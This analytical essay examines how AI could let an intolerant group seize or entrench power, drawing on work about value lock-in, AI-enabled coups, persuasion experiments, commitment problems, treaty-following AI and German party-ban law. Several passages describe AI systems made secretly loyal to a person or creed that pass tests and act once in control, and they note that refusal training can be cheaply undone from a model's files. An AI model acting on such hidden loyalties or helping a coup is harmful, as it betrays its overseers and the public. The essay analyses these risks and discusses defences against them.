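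Even a well-aligned system might change its goals as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly restart the original version and ask it to judge difficult cases, or let many copies vote. Voting removes only random errors, since an argument that persuaded one copy would probably persuade the others. An institution that feared such arguments could keep its systems from encountering them or, at the extreme, stop all philosophical inquiry.

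The last step, defence, assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and wants to stay in power. Its AI systems would do every essential job, so nobody could harm it by going on strike. They could also outnumber the population and watch everybody. Finnveden and his co-authors think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building devastating weapons or settling in space beyond the institution's reach. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the institution.

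Their figures allow a rough estimate of what total surveillance would cost the example community. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. At that price, assigning one AI watcher to each of the community's 49.5 million neighbours, day and night, would cost about $4.3 trillion a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. If it fell by a factor of 100, the surveillance would cost about $43 billion a year, or $87,000 per member of the community. That is still too much for most communities of half a million, but a government could afford it.

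Finnveden and his co-authors consider the steps about memory and defence solid but are less sure that values can be kept from drifting. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation. The argument is persuasive on these points, but its main limitation is that it starts after someone has already gained dominant power. The claim about defence concerns an institution that "a large majority of the world's economic and military powers" agree to set up, which would be far more powerful than a group making up 1% of one country.

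Outsiders remain a threat to an intolerant group that has not achieved dominance. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

Finnveden and his co-authors also think that a dominant institution would have little need to censor anyone, because the population could not threaten it. An intolerant regime in that position would probably suppress dissent anyway, because it sought power to enforce conformity.

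### Lock-in without a world ruler

MacAskill argues that lock-in could happen even if no single institution dominated at the start. One country could use AI to enforce its constitution at home and keep a stable share of world power. This would be easier if defending territory took far fewer resources than conquering it (defence-dominance). Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, especially between distant star systems.

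MacAskill also argues that rulers could reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is very likely to survive for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. This can continue indefinitely only if the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in every period, however long the period is, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and its chance of survival keeps dropping towards zero. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. AI that removed the threat of coups, succession crises and invasion would make each period safer than the one before.

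The same process could protect liberal values. MacAskill suggests that if the United States led the development of superintelligent AI and built its constitutional ideals into the institutions that followed, the country's founders would have shaped the distant future. He guesses that events this century will settle about a third of today's uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

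### How fanatics might gain power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could take power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to himself, which would pass an army's tests and act on that loyalty once they controlled its weapons. A few insiders could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into computers until the group was strong enough to stage a coup.

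Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to the strongest ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. If these measures worked, an AI system asked to help with a coup might refuse, much as a soldier might.

The people in these scenarios already run a government, an army or an AI company. The example community runs none of these, so it is badly placed to stage a coup. But an AI could be made secretly loyal to a creed as easily as to a person. A few believers in the right jobs at an AI company, who would have good reason not to preach, might achieve more than the other half a million members.

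The fanaticism essay predicts that fanatics will die out rather than conquer the world. It counts three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of that output. Open societies also attract migrants and allies more easily and learn faster. These advantages grow over time, so fanatics' prospects get worse the longer AGI takes to arrive.

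Fanatics' best chance is a sudden seizure of power. The essay notes that most fanatics who have ruled came to power through coups or revolutions, as Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution did. Fanatics want total victory more than other people do, and they will kill and die for it. People also take their threats more seriously. New movements can grow fast, and the Holocaust began less than 25 years after the founding of the Nazi party. The essay suggests that AI could speed up this growth by tailoring an extreme ideology to each person.

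This history shows how some fanatics came to power, but it omits the many who tried and failed. AI might also reduce some of fanatics' advantages, since a willingness to die for the cause matters less if machines do the fighting. The essay acknowledges that AI may make it possible to seize power with little bloodshed, which would give ambitious people who are not fanatics a chance to do so.

The essay describes a third outcome, between defeat and conquest, in which fanatics permanently keep a small share of the world. It cites a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus that gave a 74% chance that several powers would share the most advanced AI. North Korea already survives with an economy of only about $30 billion, partly because it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who intervenes. AI could help such a regime crush dissent at home, and its rulers might live indefinitely. Other countries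 might decide that a war to remove the regime was not worth fighting, or that they had no right to interfere.

This seems the most plausible of the bad outcomes, since fanatics would not have to defeat anyone stronger than themselves. Toleration would survive in most of the world, but the regime's subjects and their descendants might never be able to leave. The essay argues that even 1% of the accessible universe under fanatical rule could contain an astronomical amount of suffering. It also warns against trying to remove fanatics from power whatever the consequences, because that could lead to war.

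### Whether liberal institutions can prevent dominance

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib reply that writers on the long-term future underestimate markets and democracy. They compare these writers to Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a revolution could avert them. He did not foresee that governments would create welfare states and break up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal societies to find similar solutions to problems caused by AI.

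Goldstein and Salib object to the lock-in argument because no institution in history has been dominant in the sense it requires. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights all exist partly to prevent such dominance. Groups in a free society have little reason to hand permanent power to a single body, since they can make binding agreements through contracts and legislation. They conclude that the likelihood of lock-in depends mainly on institutions, and that strengthening liberal ones may be the best protection against it.

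This is a good reply to the suggestion that most of the world's powers might agree to create a dominant institution. It applies less to a group that seizes power without anyone's agreement. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks. One reason no institution has become dominant is that every ruler has depended on people who could refuse to obey, and AI could end that dependence. Another is that the world has been divided among rival powers, which AI would not necessarily change.

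Goldstein and Salib also think that if one private company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, voters could easily regulate or expropriate it, because the majority would gain from doing so. Similarly, if many citizens owned AI systems, a government that relied on taxing those owners would need their cooperation, as it now needs workers'. Both arguments assume that the courts and police can still enforce the law. A company whose machines could defeat the police could ignore the voters' decision, and a government with such machines would not have to bargain with taxpayers.

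They also argue that AI systems may have goals of their own. A dictator might then have to bargain with his AI soldiers as earlier dictators did with human ones. This would limit his power, but it would help his subjects only if the systems' goals were compatible with the subjects' freedom. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if alignment fails, AI systems will probably end up ruling everyone. Systems that share most human values and refuse to help with a coup would be much better for the public.

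Goldstein and Salib also argue that isolation makes a person's views less likely to survive. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome truths may die there, and his views may die with him. If he preaches to everybody instead, he may learn something from his listeners. They conclude that views held by people who engage with others will do better in the long run, if open discussion favours truth over merely catchy ideas.

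AI could make isolation much easier, because a closed community would no longer need outsiders for medicine, engineering or research. It would still lose the benefits of trade and might fall further behind each year. But falling behind would end the community only if a stronger group were able and willing to take it over. If it can defend itself easily, a poor and isolated community can survive indefinitely, as North Korea has so far. Isolation therefore makes it harder for an intolerant creed to spread but may not make it disappear.

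Goldstein and Salib doubt that locked-in values would weaken the case for liberalism, because markets benefit people even when the participants are selfish. Their argument is conditional on everyone taking part in well-governed markets and democracies. An intolerant group that gained enough power would remove that condition.

On balance, Goldstein and Salib are right that the lock-in argument leaves out the hardest step, which is gaining dominance. A small sect outside government is unlikely to dominate even its own country, let alone the world, while others have more and better AI. Goldstein and Salib's case is weaker when applied to people who already control powerful AI, since they might be able to take over before courts or voters could respond. It is weaker still when applied to a regime that wants only to keep the power it has.

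### What AI offers the tolerant side

AI can also help people argue with the intolerant. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that short conversations with an AI system substantially reduced American participants' belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and why, and the system responded to their reasons. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

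In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then investigated why these conversations worked, through two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants began with an average confidence of about 80 out of 100 in their chosen theory. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or presented the exchange as a debate. When they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

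In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered participants' confidence in their theory by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. About 23% of the participants who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it. A single written message that addressed the participant's reasons was roughly four-fifths as effective as a conversation.

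Two results are relevant to close-knit groups. In the first experiment, when the AI used evidence, confidence fell by 8 points on average among people who considered the theory very important to their view of the world. In the second, Costello and colleagues found that the conversation reduced confidence by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did among the quarter of participants whose friends and family were most likely to agree with them. Argument can evidently sway some people whose friends share their beliefs. But these participants had volunteered for a study, and a sect can forbid its members to talk to a critical AI system.

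In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a large language model within eleven days of each event reduced belief by about 7 points, even though little was known about the Trump gunman. In the Kirk study, the conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low, at about 12 out of 100. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who strongly favour violence.

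Intolerant groups can also use AI to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI system a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When instructed to argue for the theory, the AI substantially increased average belief in it, and arguing against a theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for one. Participants also trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy than after it had argued against one. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, but people who use only their own sect's AI systems would never receive them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that dialogues with AI weaken particular false beliefs but don't build a lasting ability to spot others.

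All these studies concern beliefs about facts. The example community's creed may include factual claims, such as that outsiders are plotting against it, and evidence might weaken belief in those. But its central belief is that all other creeds ought to disappear, and the experiments do not show that an AI system could talk anyone out of that. The results are still encouraging for anyone who relies on argument, because a conversation takes minutes, while Rawls's stabilising forces may take generations. A society that wanted to use AI in this way would have to ensure that the sect's members were free to listen.

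### Who has advanced AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Most people can pay to use the public models, but these run on computers controlled by the company or its partners, so the company can monitor customers and cut them off. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, are Chinese and some months behind. Their developers cannot monitor private use or revoke access.

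Computing power is harder to obtain than an AI model. Even China's biggest technology companies have much less of it than their American rivals, so a community of half a million people probably couldn't run AI on the scale that a state can.

The example community could therefore already have expert advice that is only a few months out of date, and nobody outside would have to approve its questions. It depends less on sympathetic scientists than a similar community would have ten years ago. It lacks enough computers, and the robots or weapons for them to control, to replace an army and a police force. To impose its creed on fifty million people today, it would still need to recruit a great many of them.

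## Acting too late, acting too early, and promises that cannot bind

The example community cannot yet impose its creed, so its neighbours can still choose when to respond. Rawls makes an exception for a sect that grows too fast for just institutions to win it over, so the choice depends partly on speed. Waiting for clear evidence of danger is safe only if the country would still have time to correct the problem before the point of no return. Correction might take decades of argument and friendly contact, or a new law, a court case and the removal of some machines.

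### How long a country can wait

Let the community's power be its share of whatever would decide a struggle for control of the country, such as soldiers, money or machines. Suppose this share is now 1%, the same as its share of the population. Its odds against everyone else are then 1 to 99. At odds of 1 to 1 it has half of all the power, which the model treats as the point of no return. The odds have to double about 6.6 times to get there. If other people take notice only when the community has 10% of the power, its odds are already 1 to 9, and about 3.2 doublings remain. In general, if others take notice at a share *s*:

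time left = doubling time × log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*)

Early Christianity is an example of slow growth. The sociologist Rodney Stark guessed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, doubling about every 20 years. Peter Turchin tested this guess against two sets of records in *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*. A growth curve fitted to the number of Christian names in Egyptian papyri came very close to Stark's, and it also predicted the proportion of Christians among Roman office-holders after 330. The curve is S-shaped because the ratio of Christians to non-Christians doubles at a steady rate. But the estimated growth rate depends on the starting number. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, the biblical scholar Bart Ehrman starts from about 20 followers and needs growth of 56% a decade to reach 6 million, a tenth of the empire,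 by 312.

Turchin doubts that modern technology has made conversion much faster, because people mostly convert through close personal ties. But a community that gains power through machines does not have to wait for converts. The table shows what happens at three speeds.

| Odds double every | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 69 years | 63 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | 6 years |
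| 6 months | 21 months | 19 months |

The six-month rate is an assumption chosen to illustrate a fast case. Nobody has observed a small community gaining power over a whole country at that speed.

Suppose correction takes three years, including an investigation, new legislation and a court challenge. In the slow case the country has 60 years to spare. In the fast case the community reaches half the power 17 months before the country has finished. To finish in time, the country would have to start when the community had about 1.5% of the power, less than four months from now. A court that insists on imminent danger would be right to wait in the slow case, but would wait too long in the fast one. Yet dozens of groups could each have 1.5% of a country's power, and hardly any of them would be planning to rule it.

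The model leaves out many things, including how fast the neighbours' power grows. The odds double only if the community's power grows faster than theirs. If its power doubled every six months and theirs every eight, the odds would double every two years.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could pull away from all the others economically. Growth might speed up as an economy gets larger, because AI would let countries turn output directly into more labour. But this favours whoever has more than half of world output, since smaller economies can trade with one another and copy the leader's inventions. A community with 1% would fall further behind unless its AI was much better than its neighbours'. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take such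 a community only to 8%.

In a growth model from RAND, an American research organisation, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If only the community had this advantage, the ratio of its economy to the rest of society's would double about every 19 years, which is close to Stark's rate.

The model could also be too optimistic. A group acting by surprise might need only a quarter of the power to seize control, which would cut the fast case from 19 months to less than 10. Its power might also jump without warning, for instance after a single discovery. The safe waiting time could be anything from months to decades, so it is worth measuring how quickly a group's capacity is growing relative to everyone else's.

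### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

Suppose the community's leaders see why their neighbours are worried and promise never to use force. Research on war suggests that even a sincere promise may not help. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer. One reason they may fail to reach it is the commitment problem, which arises when one side would have an incentive to break the agreement later and nobody could stop it.

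In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide something valuable, and one of them is about to become stronger. The rising state would promise its rival a generous future share to avoid an attack now, but the rival knows that the rising state can demand more once it is stronger. If the declining state expects to lose a lot of power compared with the damage a war would do, it does better to attack at once. This can happen even if neither state is mistaken about the other's motives or intent on conquest. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later.

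Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the speed of the change is crucial. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight when:

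Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

Here Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If the community's chance of winning jumped from almost nothing to 50%, its neighbours would do better to fight beforehand unless fighting would destroy at least a third of the prize.

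The same rise spread over ten years, at five points a year, would give them no reason to fight in any particular year. But toleration can still end peacefully in these models. The weakening side avoids war by conceding a little more each time, so the neighbours could gradually give up their freedom of worship without ever reaching a point where resisting was better than conceding again.

Both models concern states with no authority above them. Inside a country, the government can normally hold a community to its promises because it can overpower it. The commitment problem becomes serious only if the community might become too strong for the police and the army to control. The models also assume that both sides see fighting as a loss. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics may welcome conflict and that their overconfidence makes them less likely to settle.

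*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sacrifices made in advance prove little, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and so will make the same sacrifices to look peaceful. Similarly, the community could remove from its scriptures the plan to abolish other creeds, but a leadership that still meant to carry out the plan would have good reason to do the same.

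A penalty for breaking the promise works better, as long as it exceeds the gain. In the earlier illustration of Lewis's treaty of toleration, victory was worth 100 and coexistence 60, so a community certain of victory would have to lose more than 40 by breaking its word. Somebody would also have to be able to impose that loss after the community had won. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A sincere leader may die, or find domination more attractive once it becomes possible.

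### The case for early suppression and how it can backfire

If promises cannot bind the community and clear evidence would leave too little time to respond, the country's only chance may be to act while the community is still weak. Waiting too long also seems the worse mistake, because the country may never get another chance to act, whereas if it wrongly suppresses a harmless community, it can later apologise and return the community's machines.

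*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to states. It describes a system of deterrence in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. According to Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, this could include cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The proposal is easier to defend than a ban on a religion because the targets would be machines.

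However, a group that expects an attack will try to avoid it. Fearon notes that states may conceal their strength if revealing it would make them vulnerable. Before the two countries went to war in 1904, Japan's leaders knew the quality of their army much better than Russia's leaders did. They could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed an announcement, and proof would have revealed Japan's plans.

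If the country announces that it will suppress the community at 10% of total power, the community has reason to hide its machines, arm itself and hurry. Suppose it hides them well enough that nobody notices until it has 20%. Its odds then have to double only twice more for it to reach half of total power, which takes a year at the six-month rate, or eight months if it also speeds up so that its odds double every four months. A policy meant to prevent a takeover would have cut the country's time to respond from 19 months to eight. Members who never intended to carry out the creed's plan would also want protection from suppression, so outsiders would find it harder to tell them from the zealots.

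The value of surprise makes this worse. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In his model, no peaceful settlement is stable if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Sabotage could create such an advantage if whoever disabled the other side's computers first would probably win.

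The size of the possible disaster does not by itself justify suppression, because suppression could make the disaster more likely. Suppose the community, if left alone, has a 1% chance of ending everyone else's freedom. If suppression would reduce that chance to 0.5%, the expected benefit could be enormous. But if suppression drove the community to arm in secret and raised the chance to 2%, the expected harm would be even larger. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well.

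Fearon's model also assumes that the winner of a war settles the dispute for good, but suppressing a creed often doesn't settle it. The emperor Diocletian began his persecution of the Christians in 303, when they may have been about a tenth of the empire's population. Ten years later Constantine granted them toleration, and by the end of the century Christian emperors had banned pagan sacrifice. Earlier emperors had also persecuted Christians when there were far fewer of them, which weakens the argument that Diocletian simply acted too late.

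The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for limiting the machines than for suppressing the creed, because the machines could leave little time to act. Closing the temples would not slow the machines, and it would certainly wrong half a million people who have broken no law.

### Inspection and staged limits

Inspection could replace guesses about the community's capacity with evidence. But Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also reveal enough to threaten its security. Officials who had seen all the community's data centres would know what to destroy. Better technology does not always solve this problem, because it can improve spying as well as monitoring (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021).

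AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can't easily discover which algorithms it is running. Inspectors would also need to establish that the community had no secret systems elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions AI systems that are credibly committed to erasing any private information they receive. If both sides trusted such a system as an inspector, it could report whether the community was within its limits without revealing anything else.

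Accurate information could still lead to conflict. Powell notes that in 1939 Britain grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than it would concede, and that this made war more likely.

Staged limits would keep the community's power from growing too quickly. The community might agree to pause after each increase in capacity until inspectors had checked its systems. Fearon observes that a rising state can benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. The limits would not have to stop growth. If the odds doubled no more than once a year, a country that noticed at 10% would have 38 months left, just enough for a correction that takes three years.

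Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a stricter, worldwide limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI but still let people use current, safe applications.

Such limits fail if capacity grows in a way that officials do not measure. Suppose officials count chips, and the community finds an algorithm that gets ten times as much useful work out of each one. If its power rose in proportion, that would equal 3.3 doublings, enough to raise its share of total power from 10% to more than half. Hardware that blocks particular capabilities might help, but Patell and Guest report that it could take several years to develop. They also point out that an AI system with no dangerous abilities of its own might still do research that leads to new weapons.

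The community would also need a reason to agree. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, some arms-control agreements rest partly on each side accepting that it is vulnerable to the other. A group that expects to gain a lasting monopoly of power has less reason to accept limits, unless it fears what will happen before it gains one.

### Guarantees and agreements enforced by AI

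The community would be more willing to accept limits if it could expect to be safe afterwards. But the government's promises are no more binding than the community's. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it believed Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. A community that surrendered its machines might likewise fear that the next government would ban its worship.

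One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to place assets in escrow, where a third party holds them as security for a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked another country, its hosts could seize or destroy the chips. The community could keep its machines in a neutral country on similar terms and still use them to run its hospitals and businesses. Its own government could not confiscate them on a whim. The arrangement would fail if the community expected to gain more from a takeover than the machines were worth, or became strong enough to take them back.

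AI might also enforce an agreement directly. Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), propose AI agents that obey their owners except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If all the community's systems worked this way, they would refuse an order to seize power. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the proposal assumes an AI system can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. No one yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. Patell and Guest add that anyone who has a trained model's files can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. The community could do this because it owns its systems.

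*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) relies on mathematical proof instead of the AI system's judgement. Before an operation can run, the agent must supply a computer-checkable proof that the operation respects the agreed constraints in every case its model allows. This could make narrow promises dependable, such as never sending commands to machines outside the community's land. It offers no protection in situations the model omits or against systems that bypass the checker. Nobody knows how to express "do not oppress your neighbours" as a formal constraint.

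Patell and Guest also think narrow rules are easier to enforce in weapons. A drone that shuts down outside a permitted area only has to detect its location. A drone that fires only in self-defence has to detect an attack, and its owner could try to make it fire by staging one. Automatic penalties have a similar problem. If a switch cut off the community's power supply whenever it detected an attack, the community's enemies could try to trigger it with false evidence.

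Any such agreement would also have to cover future AI systems, which the present ones will help build. The community's systems could refuse to work on successors that lacked the same restrictions. But Patell and Guest warn that people could misuse this technique to lock in bad principles, and an intolerant group might use it to make its creed permanent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that the ability to make binding commitments can enable extortion, because it makes threats as believable as promises.

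None of these measures is reliable enough on its own, but Patell and Guest think that several together might be. They need only make the neighbours confident enough not to attack, and they need to last only until the balance of power becomes safer, perhaps because the neighbours have acquired comparable AI. The community and the government are most likely to agree on them while the community still has only 1% of the power, because the community then has a great deal to gain from a guarantee and the government can still make it keep its side of the bargain.

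## Legal tests for restricting movements that would end democracy

If the community rejects every agreement, the government has to decide whether it can legally use force against people who have committed no crime. German and American courts and the European Court of Human Rights have considered similar questions for about a century, mostly in cases about political parties. Their tests draw on five factors: a movement's aim, its capacity, its probability of success, how soon it could succeed (imminence), and how bad the result would be (gravity). The courts combine these factors differently, so one might ban a movement that another would have to allow.

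### Loewenstein's case for militant democracy

A militant democracy restricts parties or movements that seek to abolish it, even when they use legal means. Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) that fascists had learned to use democratic freedoms as a "Trojan horse". They ran for parliament, used parliamentary immunity when they spoke, and built private armies that they called bodyguards. They obeyed the letter of the law until the state was too weak to resist them. Governments that believed they owed every party equal treatment felt unable to stop them. Loewenstein concluded that democracies should defend themselves "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

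Loewenstein himself raised the objection that governments cannot suppress an idea for long. Germany outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back as soon as the law lapsed. He replied that fascism was only a technique for gaining power, which governments could defeat once they understood it. This was doubtful even for fascism, since he listed antisemitism and hatred of Marxism among the beliefs that fascists in most countries shared. His reply plainly does not apply to the example community, which has a creed and would presumably keep believing in it if it were banned.

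Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) described four countries that had fought back against antidemocratic movements. Finland first excluded the Communists, under pressure from the nationalist Lapua movement, and then used the same laws against the Lapuans when they rebelled. It later banned private party armies and the wearing of political uniforms. A fascist party remained legal but became unimportant. Czechoslovakia gave its government power to dissolve subversive parties, and its democracy was still working when Loewenstein wrote.

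The other two cases are less encouraging. President Päts of Estonia used emergency powers against a fascist movement and then governed through his own single party. Loewenstein expected this to be temporary, but Päts had not restored free competition between parties when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940. In Austria, Chancellor Dollfuss outlawed extremists on both sides in 1933. The next year he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state.

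In two of Loewenstein's four examples, the man who held the emergency powers ended free elections. Loewenstein condemned Dollfuss but offered no rule for distinguishing Austria's course from Finland's in advance. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* traces such problems to his work's lack of a systematic moral justification. I-CONnect's *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* adds that his approach assumes a well-meaning government, whereas democracies today are more likely to decay through small, often legal steps.

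### What the Weimar Republic banned

Loewenstein blamed the fall of the Weimar Republic partly on its "lack of militancy". Yet the republic had a law for its own protection, which the Reichstag passed 303 to 102 after right-wing terrorists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922. Madej, in *Juristische Vergangenheitsaufarbeitung*, reports more than 40 party bans in the Weimar years, while Erbentraut (2013), in *Ist ein Verbot der NPD sinnvoll?*, counts 28, including the dissolution of the Nazi party throughout Germany in 1923.

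The authorities also restricted speech. Informed Comment (2025) reports more than 200 prosecutions over antisemitic speech in the fifteen years before Hitler took office, and several states banned him from speaking between 1925 and 1927. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, Prussia alone shut down 99 newspapers in two years.

These measures had large gaps. Madej explains that the bans did not extend to successor organisations and depended on ministers who became less and less willing to use them. Nazi candidates and their allies stood under another name in May 1924 and won 32 seats. Hitler left prison less than nine months after a court sentenced him to five years for treason, and Bavaria lifted its ban on his party in February 1925. UnHerd (2026) describes how Thuringia became a haven for the movement. The national government banned political uniforms in 1932, but Loewenstein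 notes that the ban lasted less than two months and that the states, which had to enforce it, could not agree to do so.

FIRE cites a professor who uses the term "Weimar Fallacy" for the belief that restricting speech would have stopped the Nazis. Informed Comment argues that the republic's real failure was leaving political violence largely unpunished. The history refutes the claim that Weimar fell because it tolerated everyone, but it is weaker evidence about what a consistent ban would have done. A paper by the Bundestag's research service describes the far right as splintered and weakened after 1923, while Hitler was in prison, though the economy was also recovering by then. The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, long after the 1923 bans had ended.

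Germans also disagreed about what Weimar's collapse had taught them. In 1952 West Germany's constitutional court used the rise of the Nazis to justify banning a party. Zeitgeschichte-online contrasts the court's view with that of Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer who had practised in Berlin under Hitler. Fraenkel began *The Dual State* (1941) by describing martial law as the constitution of the Third Reich. The decree that suspended civil liberties in February 1933 relied on the same emergency article that earlier governments had used to defend the republic. A power to restrict enemies of the constitution passes to whoever governs next, so Weimar shows the danger of emergency powers as well as the danger of powers that are too weak.

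### The German tests

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was designed to correct both faults. Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or the behaviour of its adherents show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The government or either chamber of parliament can ask for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one.

The court first used this power in 1952, against the Socialist Reich Party. The party saw itself as the successor to the Nazi party, according to Humanistische Union's *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*. Madej recounts that it had won 11% of the vote and 16 seats in Lower Saxony in 1951. The party tried to dissolve itself before the verdict so that its deputies could keep their seats, but the court cancelled the seats, confiscated the party's property and outlawed any successor, which closed the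 main gap in the Weimar bans.

In 1956 the court banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), which had won only 2.2% of the vote in the previous federal election. The judges required a party to have a hostile aim and an aggressive commitment to pursuing it, but they held that they could ban such a party even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

The court abandoned that position in 2017, when it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the party wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community" and was working systematically towards it. But it had fewer than 6,000 members, no seats in any state parliament and no potential allies. Under a condition they called potentiality, the judges now required "specific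 and weighty indications" that success was at least possible, and they found none. They left the party's acts of intimidation to the police and the criminal courts.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) sets out the rest of the test. The protected core consists of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, so a party may campaign for a monarchy or for abolishing the federal states. Because a party's real aims may differ from its programme, judges look for them in its training materials and its leaders' speeches. They may hold the party responsible for an ordinary member's political acts only if it approved or condoned them. The party must work towards its hostile aims, not just profess them, but it need not have broken any law or created a specific danger, since a ban is meant to prevent dangers from arising.

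Under this test, a court can ban a party only if it threatens the protected core, but a worse threat does not lower the amount of evidence the court needs. Timing is difficult because the state has to wait until a party might succeed and then finish the case before it succeeds. The first attempt to ban the NPD collapsed in 2003 because the state had informants among the party's leaders. The second took a little over three years from application to judgment, about as long as correction is assumed to take in the timing model of the fast and slow cases.

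After the 2017 ruling, parliament amended the constitution so that the court could cut off public funding to a party with hostile aims even if it had no chance of success. In January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, from this funding for six years. Withdrawing a subsidy restricts people much less than dissolving their party, so it is reasonable to require less evidence of danger. But judges then again decide without considering whether the party could succeed, as they did in 1956.

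### The Alternative for Germany in late 2026

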